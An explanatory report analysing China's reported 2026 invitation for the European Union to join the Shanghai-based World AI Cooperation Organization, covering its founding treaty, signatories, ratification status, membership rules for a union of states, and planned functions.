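# China's invitation to the European Union to join the World AI Cooperation Organization

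## What China proposed and what is known about it

In October 2026 the Brussels news outlet Rapporteur, citing unnamed sources, reported that China had proposed that the European Union join the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), a new intergovernmental body based in Shanghai. According to Rapporteur, China had approached the European Commission, the EU's executive, and the Commission had told experts from the member states about the proposal in the week of 19 October. On 23 October a Commission spokesperson said that the EU had received no formal invitation. No text of the proposal is public.

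China initiated the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), and delegations from 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), described it as an independent intergovernmental organization that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. The EU would be an unusual member, since the think tank CEIAS, in *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), described the founding signatories as countries of the Global South, roughly the developing world. According to Rapporteur, no EU member state has joined.

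The United States is also gathering partners, mainly through Pax Silica, which it launched in December 2025 to secure AI supply chains. The EU joined in June 2026. *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that two months later the US government was drafting a letter to tell 35 countries that they could not belong to both camps. If China did approach the EU, it did so after the EU had joined Pax Silica.

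The EU is a union of 27 states that have handed some of their powers to common bodies. The Commission proposes EU laws, checks that member states apply them and negotiates most agreements with the outside world. In the Council, ministers from the 27 governments make decisions, including whether the EU enters a treaty. The European Parliament, which citizens elect directly, amends and passes most laws together with the Council. Presidents and prime ministers meet separately as the European Council, which sets the EU's general direction, and newspapers usually mean them when they write "EU leaders". A proposal like China's would therefore naturally go to the Commission first, but the Commission cannot bind the EU to a treaty on its own.

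### The report and its gaps

Rapporteur published its story on 22 or 23 October. The Azerbaijani news site Zerkalo.az relayed it on the 23rd in a short Russian-language article, *Китай предложил ЕС присоединиться к альянсу в сфере ИИ* ("China has proposed that the EU join an AI alliance", 2026). The article reports China's approach and the briefing of national experts. The rest is mostly background: China and the United States are competing to build stronger models and forming international groupings, Europe is behind, and the Commission has already signed up to Pax Silica for the whole EU.

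Rapporteur's figure of 28 member countries for WAICO looks unreliable. It is one fewer than the number that signed in July and well below the 38 signatories that Stanciuc reported in August. The figure may be old, or it may leave out China. The discrepancy suggests that Rapporteur's information about WAICO was less current than its information about what the Commission was telling member states, but it has no bearing on whether China made an offer.

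It is also unclear who made the proposal for China, or when. Zerkalo.az named no person or ministry and gave no date. The foreign ministry is an obvious candidate, since Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed the founding agreement. The commerce ministry was in talks with the Commission for much of the year, and staff at China's mission to the EU in Brussels could have raised the matter in an ordinary meeting. The Commission briefed the experts in the week of 19 October, and China may have made its proposal some time before that.

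It is also unclear what form the proposal took. The EU would be expected to answer a minister's signed letter with a signed reply, but it could respond much less formally to a remark made on the sidelines of a meeting, and the Chinese side could later treat such a remark as a misunderstanding if the EU declined. Diplomats often sound each other out this way before putting anything in writing, because a public refusal embarrasses the side that asked.

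It is unclear what China was offering. "Join" suggests full membership, with any votes and dues that go with it. But international organizations often have looser arrangements, such as observer status, in which a government attends meetings without taking on a member's obligations, or a cooperation agreement between two secretariats. In Zerkalo.az's headline China invites the EU, while in the article's opening sentence it invites the European Commission. This difference is probably just loose wording. Still, the article's wording alone doesn't rule out a proposal that the Commission send officials to Shanghai for meetings, which would be a smaller step than the EU acceding to a treaty.

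It is also unclear who the "national experts" were, because Zerkalo.az did not name the group. The Commission runs standing groups of national officials on most of the subjects it regulates, including the AI Board, where member states coordinate how they apply the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence. Commission officials also brief the Council's working parties, in which diplomats and civil servants prepare ministers' decisions. The Commission was probably treating the proposal as technology policy if it consulted the AI Board, and as foreign policy if it consulted the working party on Asia, whose members are closer to those who would have to approve a negotiation.

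Still, the core of the story is plausible. The claim that national experts were briefed is specific, and it would be risky to invent an event with so many witnesses. The story also fits what China had been saying in public for months. On 17 June, a month before the signing, Wang Yi told a news conference that China welcomed all parties, as Zhao (2026) reported in *China welcomes wider participation in global AI cooperation body*. An approach to the EU would have extended that general invitation to a specific party.

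### What the Commission and China have said

On 23 October, the day Zerkalo.az relayed the story, European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that the EU had received no formal invitation to join WAICO, according to EconoTimes's *EU Joins U.S.-Led Pax Silica* (2026). EconoTimes still gave this as the Commission's position on 29 October.

This does not necessarily contradict Rapporteur. A Chinese official could have raised the idea, and the Commission could have told the member states about it, without China issuing a formal invitation. In EconoTimes' paraphrase, Regnier did not rule out an informal approach, which makes one the most likely explanation of the two accounts together. This is only an interpretation, because EconoTimes gave the statement one sentence, in an article mainly about computing centres and Pax Silica, and did not report the question Regnier was answering. If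 a journalist asked him whether a formal invitation had arrived, he was just answering the question, and his use of the word "formal" is weak evidence of an informal approach.

Without a formal invitation, the Commission has nothing to accept or decline and no reason to ask the Council for permission to negotiate. Regnier neither welcomed the idea of membership nor ruled it out.

Three days later, on 26 October, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that China welcomed more countries to join WAICO. The state news agency Xinhua reported his remarks, and People's Daily Online republished the article as *China welcomes more countries to explore pathways for AI capacity-building cooperation* (2026). Guo had been asked about a Chinese progress report on AI capacity building, which means training, technical help and shared resources for countries with little AI expertise. He talked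 about the Global South, a stronger voice for developing countries, and each country's right to choose its own path in AI, but did not mention the EU. This was the same general welcome that Wang Yi had extended in June, and Guo neither confirmed nor denied that China had approached the Commission.

It has not been established whether any member state's government or member of the European Parliament has taken a public position on the proposal, or whether the EU's leaders raised it when they discussed AI in Dublin on 13 November.

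### EU-China relations in 2026

The report appeared during a busy and fairly tense year in EU-China relations. Much of the detail below comes from Xinhua, the newspaper China Daily, and Global Times, a tabloid owned by the Communist Party's People's Daily. All three are Chinese state media and present the disputes from China's side.

The quarrel is mainly about trade. The EU buys much more from China than it sells there, and the gap has been growing. On 29 May, after an internal debate, the Commission said it would keep engaging with China while pursuing a stronger "de-risking strategy", according to MLex's *A more 'robust, coherent' response to China is needed, EU Commission says* (2026). De-risking is the EU's word for reducing harmful dependence on China without ending trade. One such proposal would force companies to avoid relying too heavily on a single source of supply. Chinese foreign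 ministry spokesperson Lin Jian rejected it on 8 June, as Xinhua reported in *China calls for joint efforts with EU to promote economic, trade cooperation* (2026). Lin argued that European firms choose their suppliers for cost, technology and efficiency, and that this kind of "diversification" is really protectionism.

In another dispute, closer to AI, China objects to a draft revision of the EU's Cybersecurity Act that could shut Chinese technology suppliers out of parts of the European market. The EU institutions were working on the revision while China was offering them cooperation on AI. The draft would let the EU identify "countries of cybersecurity concern" and classify companies from those countries as high-risk suppliers because of "non-technical risks", which broadly means risks that arise from a supplier's home state and its laws rather than from a fault in the product. China raised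 the draft at a meeting of the World Trade Organization (WTO) in Geneva on 4 June, according to Global Times' *China raises grave concerns over EU's proposed laws at WTO meeting* (2026). It called the criteria arbitrary and asked the EU to delete or substantially amend them. It also objected to a second bill, the Industrial Accelerator Act, for discriminating against particular countries.

The two sides kept talking and set up a trade and investment consultation mechanism, with one or two ministerial meetings a year. After the mechanism's first meeting, China's Ministry of Commerce named AI and the green transition as emerging sectors in which the two sides would work to expand cooperation. In Brussels at the end of June, EU trade commissioner Maroš Šefčovič told reporters that he wanted tangible results by October (The Standard, *EU trade chief wants results on trade talks with China by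 October*, 2026).

Šefčovič and Chinese commerce minister Wang Wentao met in Beijing on 8 and 9 October and reached 16 points of consensus. *China, EU reach 16-point consensus on areas including trade, investment, export controls* (Global Times, 2026) lists them, based on a joint statement released by the Chinese commerce ministry. The main result was an understanding on trade in hybrid vehicles. The ministers also agreed to keep exploring tariff cuts on certain goods. On electric cars, they agreed to continue reviewing price undertakings, in which a manufacturer promises to sell above a minimum price and is exempted from the EU's anti-subsidy duties in return. They planned a video meeting for January 2027 and a third full meeting for March.

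AI came up again in Beijing, though only in passing. A Chinese commerce ministry official said afterwards that the two sides saw significant potential for cooperation in AI, new energy, services, the digital economy and low-carbon development, according to Xinhua's *China, EU reaffirm stable, balanced ties as key trading partners* (2026). The official also described a more concrete commitment, that the EU would work towards resolving important export licensing cases involving China in dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses.

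The good mood did not extend to other parts of the relationship. On 9 October, while the ministers were finishing their talks, China's mission to the EU protested against a report on EU-China political relations that the European Parliament had issued two days before. The mission accused the Parliament of ideological bias on Taiwan, Hong Kong, Xinjiang and human rights, and of applying the idea of security too broadly to economic matters (Global Times, *Chinese Mission to EU firmly opposes European Parliament report*, 2026). A week later, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that the EU would propose further restrictions on Chinese imports because the deal on hybrids would not fix the imbalance. Chen (2026) relayed her remark from Reuters to Chinese readers in *China, EU key forces in upholding multilateral trade*.

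Brussels was also debating a new trade measure, nicknamed "Section 301" after the provision of American law that lets the US government impose tariffs on countries whose trade practices it judges unfair. In China Daily's *EU gets rebuke for trade curb proposals* (2026), experts called the European version a negotiating tactic that would backfire and that the EU was unlikely to carry out in full. They may be right, but China Daily would probably have published that view whether or not it was correct. By the end of October, the Commission was reportedly considering extending the hybrid-car understanding to other sectors, while China repeated that it would respond firmly to discriminatory curbs, according to China Daily's *EU urged to treat Chinese firms fairly* (2026).

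The WAICO proposal may be connected to the trade talks, but this is conjecture. The ministers spoke well of cooperation on AI on 9 October, and within two weeks the Commission was telling national experts about a Chinese proposal on that subject. China had reasons to make a friendly offer, and membership of an organization was easier to offer than a concession on cars or rare earths. Zerkalo.az described the proposal as part of the contest between China and the United States over AI and did not mention the trade talks. Chen, writing within a week of Rapporteur's story, reviewed the month's dealings between China and the EU but did not mention WAICO. The review ran from the 16 points to another meeting between Wang Wentao and Bernd Lange, who chairs the European Parliament's trade committee. According to the Chinese ministry, Wang asked for broader cooperation in emerging sectors, and Lange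 said that the EU was willing to explore new areas.

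## How the organization was founded and who can belong to it

Rapporteur reported China's approach to the EU in October 2026, fifteen months after WAICO was proposed and three months after its treaty was signed. China had collected 38 signatures, none from an EU state. No country had ratified the treaty, so if the report is right, China was asking the EU to join a body that probably did not yet exist in law.

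### From proposal to treaty

Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed the organization on 26 July 2025, when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. He argued that AI governance was fragmented and that countries needed a broadly agreed framework and rules, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). China had already issued a Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023 and an action plan on capacity building in 2024, but neither had set up a body that countries could join. Li named Shanghai as the likely headquarters.

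President Xi Jinping took up the proposal on 1 November 2025 in Gyeongju, South Korea, at the summit of APEC, a forum of 21 Pacific Rim economies that includes the United States. He hoped the organization would provide "public goods on AI" through cooperation on development strategies, governance rules and technical standards, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026), which draws on Xinhua. Six APEC members, including China, are now known to have signed.

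According to a Reuters report summarized in TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), no country had formally announced before the signing that it would join. China was still "stepping up preparations" when its government held a news conference on 17 June 2026 to present a white paper on global governance. It is not publicly known which governments helped draft the agreement between then and the signing, or whether China presented them with a finished text.

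The signing took place on 16 July 2026, the day before that year's World AI Conference opened. Wang Yi signed for China, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the other signatories included the deputy prime ministers of Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan, and Indonesia's coordinating minister for economic affairs. The ministry named Maxim Oreshkin, a senior Kremlin official, as Russia's signatory, but *Более 25 стран договорились о создании организации по сотрудничеству в сфере ИИ* ("More than 25 countries agree to create an organization for AI cooperation", 2026), in the Russian government's newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta, named the digital development minister, Maksut Shadaev. Either one of these accounts is wrong or both men signed.

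Xi announced the organization's creation the next day in his speech to the conference. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reported that he presented it as China's answer to a call from the Global South. At the same event, Guterres called the organization a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, offered to host a regional office for Central Asia, according to an AI-generated summary published by Caixin Global (2026).

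WAICO is outside the UN system, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), which relays the Chinese business magazine Caixin. Guterres's presence did not make it a UN body. UN specialized agencies, such as UNESCO, have formal agreements with the UN that govern how they work together. WAICO's commitment to the purposes of the UN Charter does not create such a tie, since any group of states can include that commitment in a treaty.

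China kept the agreement open for signature after the ceremony. Dominica's ambassador to China signed on 30 July, and Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania followed on 31 July, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Brunei and Togo sent ministers, while the others sent their ambassadors or, in Vietnam's case, the diplomat standing in for the ambassador. China now counts every signatory as a founding member, including the eight that signed after the ceremony. The EU might still be able to join on the same terms if signing is still open.

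### Who has signed

Nineteen of the 29 first signatories have been identified. The Chinese foreign ministry named five besides China, and other governments and news organizations have named another thirteen. TV BRICS's *29 countries sign agreement to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation* (2026) has the longest list, which the Moscow-based network took from an Indonesian ministry. A few governments announced their own signatures, as Uzbekistan's Ministry of Justice did in *Uzbekistan Becomes a Founding Member of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026).

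According to a Reuters breakdown relayed by TNW, the founders were Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. Those figures add up to 28, so Reuters probably left China out of the twelve. If so, the ten unidentified founders are seven African and three Asian countries.

| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30 or 31 July 2026 | Total |
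|---|---|---|---|
| Asia and the Middle East | China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Oman, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan and three unidentified | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam | 16 |
| Africa | Cameroon, Ethiopia, South Africa and seven unidentified | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo | 13 |
| Europe and the Caucasus | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | Georgia | 4 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela | Dominica | 4 |
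| Total | 29 | 8 | 37 |

None of the identified countries belongs to the EU. The unidentified ones are very unlikely to be EU members either, because Reuters placed them in Africa and Asia. Cyprus is the only EU state that a journalist might count as Asian, and Rapporteur reported in October that no EU member had joined.

The table stops at 37, made up of 29 signatories and eight later ones, which is one short of the 38 founding members that China claims. The simplest explanation would be that the figure of 29 left out China. The Chinese foreign ministry's notice allows this reading, since it reports Wang Yi's signature in its first paragraph and those of "representatives of 29 countries" separately, in its third.

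Most of the other evidence suggests that China is one of the 29 countries. Xinhua gave the total as 29, named Wang as China's signatory and listed some of "the other countries". Russia's state news agency Sputnik, in *俄罗斯政府已批准关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定* ("Russian government approves the agreement establishing the World AI Cooperation Organization", 2026), counted Russia, China and 27 more. Forum Macao's *Brazil and China among founding members of international organisation for AI co-operation* (2026), which credits a report by Agência Brasil China, also put China among the 29. These reports may not be independent, because many newsrooms worked from Xinhua's. But the Reuters breakdown adds up to 29 only if China is included, and Reuters seems to have had a list of countries.

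So a ninth country probably signed without much publicity before Stanciuc reported 38 signatories in August. Its identity is not known.

Rapporteur's figure of 28 probably comes from the July coverage. The Reuters breakdown adds up to 28 but leaves out China, which is easy to overlook. Other reports gave the number of countries besides one member, as Rifdah (2026) did in *Indonesia Joins 28 Other Nations to Launch Global AI Cooperation Body*, and a hurried reader could take the 28 for the total. Journalists made similar slips in July. Earlier the same day, Rifdah's colleague at Indonesia's public radio, Krisnawati (2026), had put the number of other signatories at 30 in *Indonesia Tandatangani Perjanjian Pendirian WAICO dengan 30 Negara* ("Indonesia signs agreement founding WAICO with 30 countries").

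### What the agreement contains

The public knows about the agreement from summaries, mostly by governments that signed it. The full text may still appear in a signatory's legal records. Serbia, for example, prints a treaty's text in the law that ratifies it, and Brazil's Congress must approve treaties that commit the country to serious obligations.

China's state broadcaster CCTV gave the fullest outline of the agreement in July, and a news site in the city of Haikou republished its report as *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* ("The World AI Cooperation Organization will focus on three areas of work", 2026). CCTV attributed its information to "relevant quarters", a stock phrase in Chinese media for unnamed officials. It reported that the agreement covers the organization's purposes, basic principles, functions, structure, decision-making procedures and membership. It did not mention a budget, withdrawal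 or entry into force, but it presented its list as incomplete, and a treaty founding an organization normally deals with all three.

The organization's purposes are the best documented part of its founding, because several governments described them in nearly the same words. The RCC, a body of communications authorities from former Soviet states, lists them in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) as wider international cooperation on AI in line with the UN Charter, better access to AI technologies and services, and "safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI solutions". Sputnik gave the same three purposes in November. *The Republic of Belarus became a co-founder* (2026), from Belarus's Ministry of Communications and Informatization, also uses the phrase "safe, ethical, and trustworthy", and Krisnawati quoted Indonesia's minister using the same three adjectives.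 Officials in Minsk, Moscow and Jakarta are unlikely to have chosen these words independently, so the phrase probably comes from the agreement itself or from a briefing paper that China sent to the signatories.

Much less is known about how the organization would make decisions. CCTV reported that members would act on the principles of sovereign equality, mutual respect and consultation. Sovereign equality suggests one vote for each member, as in the UN General Assembly, but does not guarantee it. The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB), a development bank that China founded in 2015 and that many EU states have joined, weights votes largely by shareholding. China holds more than a quarter of the votes, enough to block any decision that needs a three-quarters majority. WAICO's treaty could also give the host country or the largest contributor a special role, even though the organization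 has no shares. The EU would need to read the treaty's articles on governing bodies, voting and funding before it could judge how much influence membership would bring.

CCTV also reported that joining would not affect a country's cooperation with third parties or place "unnecessary" constraints on its AI development. The first assurance matters to the EU because it already belongs to Pax Silica. CCTV did not make clear whether it was paraphrasing a treaty clause or repeating a promise from unnamed officials. Only a clause would bind the other members, and neither could stop the United States from objecting.

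### Whether the treaty is in force

Several headlines in July were legally premature in describing the organization as established. A signature usually shows only that a state intends to join a treaty, and the state consents to be bound later, by ratification or an equivalent step. CCTV was more careful at the time, describing the signed agreement as a basis for formally establishing the organization later.

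The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which legislates between the annual sessions of China's parliament, voted to ratify the agreement on 6 November 2026. At the same meeting, it dealt with a law against cross-border corruption, a law on Antarctic activities and a revised water law, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). The one-sentence decision, which the newspaper Beijing Daily published as *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* ("Decision on ratifying the Agreement on the Establishment of the World AI Cooperation Organization", 2026), attaches no reservations and gives no date for the treaty to take effect.

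Three days later, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that China had been the first to ratify. He presented this as a sign of China's commitment to preparing the organization and said that China would work to get it running, according to Xinhua's *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* ("Foreign Ministry: more countries welcome to join the World AI Cooperation Organization", 2026). If China was first, no country had ratified before 6 November, so the treaty was almost certainly not in force when Rapporteur published its story. The signatories could have agreed to apply parts of it provisionally, as states sometimes do, but nothing in Guo's remarks about preparations suggests that they did.

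Russia followed within two weeks. Its government had approved the signing in a July order, according to Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Кабмин одобрил подписание соглашения о создании всемирной организации по ИИ* ("Cabinet approves signing of agreement to create world AI organization", 2026). On 18 November it published a decree, signed by Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin, accepting the agreement. The decree instructs Russia's foreign ministry to notify the Chinese government, according to Vesti.ru's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* ("Agreement on creating the World AI Cooperation Organization accepted", 2026). China is therefore probably the treaty's depositary, the party that keeps the original and records who has joined. If the EU ever joined, it would probably send its papers to Beijing.

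In international law, acceptance has the same effect as ratification. Under Russian law, however, parliament must ratify a treaty on joining an international organization if the treaty transfers some of the state's powers to the organization or makes the organization's decisions legally binding on Russia. The Russian government accepted this agreement by decree instead, which suggests that its lawyers found neither feature in the text. This evidence is indirect, but it fits CCTV's account of a platform for cooperation that places few constraints on its members.

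Two countries are known to have consented to be bound by the agreement. Officials have not described its rule for entry into force, so it is unclear whether two is enough. Treaties that create organizations usually require a certain number of ratifications. The AIIB's founding agreement needed ten, from countries that together held at least half of the initial capital, and it entered into force six months after the signing ceremony. If a treaty has no such rule, international law by default requires the consent of every state that negotiated it. Two would be a very low threshold for a treaty with 38 signatories, so the agreement was probably not in force at the end of November, though other signatories may have ratified it with less publicity.

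China has called every signatory a "founding member" since the day of the ceremony, which obscures the difference between signing and membership. A country normally becomes a member only once the founding treaty binds it, and some of the 38 signatories may take years to ratify or may never do so. Until the treaty enters into force, there may be no council or assembly to vote on new members, so the EU would deal directly with China and the other signatories.

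### Whether a union of states can join

The EU is not a state, and many international organizations admit only states. The wording of China's invitations suggests that WAICO may be one of them. In November, Guo said that China welcomed more *guojia*, which means both "countries" and "states". The June invitation was broader, addressed to "all parties", but China was then inviting support for an initiative and had no treaty to offer. A stronger hint is in CCTV's outline, which reported that members would explore cooperation with the UN and other "international and regional organizations". This treats bodies like the EU as partners rather than members. All 37 countries in the table are states, and members of the African Union and of ASEAN, the Southeast Asian bloc, signed individually.

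This evidence doesn't settle whether the EU can join. Spokespeople say "countries" out of habit, and an organization can have some regional bodies as members and others as partners. If China did propose that the EU join, its officials presumably thought it could, and they know the treaty better than EU officials do. They may also have meant that the EU could become an observer, or that its member states could join individually.

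Other organizations have admitted the EU, and their rules show what to look for in WAICO's membership clause. The World Trade Organization's founding agreement names the European Communities, the EU's legal predecessor, as an original member alongside the member states. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) originally admitted only states and amended its constitution in 1991 so that the Community could join. Under the amended rules, a regional organization can apply only if most of its member states belong to the FAO. When it votes, it casts one vote for each of its member states entitled to vote at the meeting.

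A membership clause copied from the FAO would prevent the EU from applying to WAICO until at least 14 of its 27 member states had joined, and none has signed. A better model would be ITER, the international project to build an experimental fusion reactor in southern France. Euratom, the EU's sister organization for nuclear energy, is a full member of ITER on behalf of its member states, which do not belong separately. China is also a member of ITER, so it has already accepted such an arrangement.

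If WAICO's agreement admits only states, China could propose an amendment to let the EU join. That would be easier before the organization starts work, but China and Russia have already consented to the current text, and the other signatories would have to agree to the change. EU countries such as France and Germany are states, so they could each sign without an amendment.

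## What the organization is meant to do

WAICO had no known projects of its own by the end of November 2026. Its programme consists of a list of functions in the treaty and three lines of work that CCTV reported in July: capacity building for developing countries, matching one member's needs with another's technology, and support for the UN. On 9 November, Guo Jiakun said WAICO would focus on practical cooperation and capacity building for the Global South, according to Xinhua.

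According to an article-by-article analysis of the treaty by Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law in Greece, membership is open to all states and the agreement takes effect after three ratifications. Two are known so far. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, reports in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* that the governing Council can admit intergovernmental organizations as observers. Observer status is therefore probably the most the EU itself could get without an amendment. SESEC also names the ten founders missing from earlier coverage: Cambodia, Myanmar, Nicaragua, Algeria, the Republic of the Congo, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal and Zambia. Reuters' breakdown evidently left out Nicaragua, not China.

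### Training, centres and weather warnings

CCTV said the priority was capacity building, through policy exchanges, technical cooperation, staff training and joint research. CCTV gave no targets. The only numbers come from Xi Jinping's speech to the World AI Conference on 17 July, which Xinhua published as *Full text: Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping* (2026). Xi promised that within five years China would offer developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminars, develop AI cooperation centres with six regional groupings, and enable 30 countries to use a Chinese weather-warning system. He gave WAICO no role in these promises.

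Stanciuc noted that nobody had independently confirmed the figure of 5,000, which is a promise about the future. It would come to 1,000 places a year, or seven or eight per country if spread across the 134 members of the Group of 77, the UN's main bloc of developing countries. A place could mean a master's degree or a week of lectures, since Xi spoke only of "training and seminar programs". Either could help a ministry that has nobody who understands AI, but would add little to a country's supply of engineers. Other Chinese institutions are making similar offers. Fudan University, for example, announced a programme for visiting scholars from the Global South during the conference, according to CGTN's *World AI Conference*.

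The six centres would serve ASEAN, the Arab League, the African Union, CELAC (a forum of Latin American and Caribbean countries), BRICS (a group of large emerging economies) and the Shanghai Cooperation Organization (a security and economic bloc of China, Russia and their neighbours). At least one of these groups, BRICS, already had a centre. In July 2025 the China-BRICS Artificial Intelligence Development and Cooperation Center set up a committee for companies, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Key alliances launched to boost China-BRICS AI cooperation* (2025). The first product announced at the launch was a guide for AI companies expanding abroad. Xi may have been promising a second BRICS centre or counting the existing one. No budget or opening date is known for any of the six.

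The weather system is called MAZU, after a Chinese sea goddess. AI forecasting models learn from decades of past weather and can produce a forecast in minutes on modest hardware, while conventional methods need a supercomputer. This makes them suitable for countries with small weather services. China's meteorological agency had presented a version for cities at the same conference a year earlier. Xi did not name the 30 countries or say how many already had the system. A forecast saves lives only if the country can get the alert to people in time, and he did not say who would pay for delivering alerts.

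China will presumably fund Xi's promises from its own budget. WAICO will be funded separately under Article 9 of the treaty, according to Magliveras. Members will pay annual dues on a scale based on the contribution classes of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency that coordinates international mail, possibly adjusted for how rich a country is. The organization can also accept money from other governments, international bodies, companies and individuals if the Council approves, and it can earn revenue from joint projects. The Council cannot set anyone's dues until the treaty takes effect, and no budget is public.

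### Matching needs with suppliers

The second line of work is closer to trade promotion. WAICO would run a platform to match supply and demand among its members, encourage them to build open-source software together, and help them with "AI Plus", the Chinese government's name for using AI in industry and public services. Officials have not explained how the matching would work. Presumably a health ministry that wanted software to read X-rays would describe what it needed, and the secretariat would look for a supplier in another member country.

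Most of the suppliers would be Chinese because most of the other members, as SESEC noted, have limited technology of their own. The rules on funding are important because a Chinese company could donate to the organization and also sell through its platform. The treaty forbids contributions that would distort WAICO's purposes, but it leaves the Council to judge which ones do.

The closest thing to an existing project is a pair of documents that China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, released at the July conference. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes them as a collection of successful AI applications from more than 20 countries and an action plan for cooperation in eight areas, including computing and security. They could become the platform's first catalogue, though no one has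 announced that they will.

Open-source projects fit the scheme well, since Chinese companies publish many of the most capable open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and adapt. But the largest of these models need a lot of hardware. During the conference, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* (Ng and Chan, 2026). Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, a model of that size takes up 1.4 terabytes, and holding it in memory would take about 18 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Smaller models need far less, but most countries have little computing power. The UN's scientific panel on AI found that the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China 15%, leaving about 10% for everyone else, as Tanner and colleagues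 report. CCTV's outline did not mention computing power.

RCC, the regional communications body, also lists harmonizing technical standards and making members' systems work together among WAICO's functions. A standard might set the format two AI agents use to exchange requests, or the method for measuring how often a model gives wrong answers. If two countries accept the same standard, a company can test its product once and sell it in both. International bodies such as the ISO and the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, already write AI standards. According to Magliveras's summary of the treaty, WAICO would "align and coordinate" standards rather than write its own.

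Magliveras thinks WAICO could go further and adopt binding rules. This seems unlikely under the present treaty, given that Russia accepted it without a parliamentary vote. Chinese standards could still spread without any rules if Chinese trainers use Chinese tools to teach officials and the platform supplies Chinese systems. SESEC leaves open whether that will happen.

### Support for the United Nations

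According to CCTV, the third line of work is to defend the UN Charter, support a stronger role for the UN, and help carry out its development goals and the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement on digital cooperation. This is the vaguest of the three and has no project or funding.

The UN has its own process for AI, consisting of a scientific panel and a global dialogue. The General Assembly set up both in resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025, a month after Li Qiang proposed WAICO. The panel has 40 members, with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. The panel found in its first report that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable ways of controlling them lagged behind. The co-chairs chose not to recommend policies because they thought this would politicize the evidence. The dialogue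 brought all 193 member states to Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, along with companies, researchers and civil society groups. It will meet again in New York in May 2027 and has no mandate beyond that, according to Tanner and colleagues.

On paper, the UN panel gathers evidence and the UN dialogue is a forum for discussion, while WAICO would have a permanent secretariat and could run projects. Its focus on training and access also matches what many governments, including those of developing countries, already wanted. In the consultations before the Geneva meeting, governments were the only group to rank capacity building first, while most other groups put safety first.

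China says it wants the UN to lead. In August, the Chinese foreign ministry's coordinator for AI affairs called the UN "the main channel for global AI governance" (Sun, 2026, *Remarks at the Convening on AI and Human Development*). António Guterres was also friendly, telling the July conference that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua. But WAICO is outside the UN system, and the official conference summary, *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference*, published by Jiemian, says only that WAICO will "explore appropriate forms of cooperation" with other organizations.

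Some outsiders expect WAICO to steer the UN rather than serve it. Basu (2026) argues in *China's Pivot on Global AI* that Beijing has moved from building infrastructure abroad to reshaping the norms and institutions of AI governance. Magliveras suggests that if the UN ever drafted rules on AI, WAICO's work could become part of the basis for them. He also says that the present UN process cannot produce binding law and that nobody there is discussing a treaty, so such rules are a long way off.

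WAICO's size limits what it could do at the UN. Its 38 signatories make up about a fifth of the General Assembly, and they may not vote together. China also did not need WAICO to pass its 2024 resolution on AI capacity building, which the Assembly adopted by consensus. The New York meeting will be an early test of whether WAICO's members take a common position or speak individually, as they did in Geneva before the organization existed.

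### The safety of powerful AI

Safety is one of WAICO's aims but not one of its three lines of work. According to Magliveras, members commit to addressing AI risks together, and the organization's functions cover only civilian uses. None of the functions he lists involves testing models, collecting accident reports or limiting what developers may build. An article on the Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, argued that a world AI organization should harmonize safety standards, run incident reporting, coordinate enforcement and help developing countries get the technology. WAICO is clearly set up to do the last of these, and its work on standards could extend to safety.

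China's leaders have said more about the risks of AI than is in the treaty. In his speech, Xi called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control. Rebecca Arcesati of the German think tank MERICS noted in DigiChina's *Forum* that the Chinese text uses the term for "loss of control", which she had not known Xi to apply specifically to AI before. She was not sure that he meant it as safety researchers do, to describe a system that pursues goals its makers did not intend. The chair's statement from the conference calls on leading developers to proceed "with prudence", build guardrails into their models and deploy them safely. It also calls for emergency mechanisms "on a global scale". China wrote the statement as host. It is not binding and assigns none of these tasks to WAICO.

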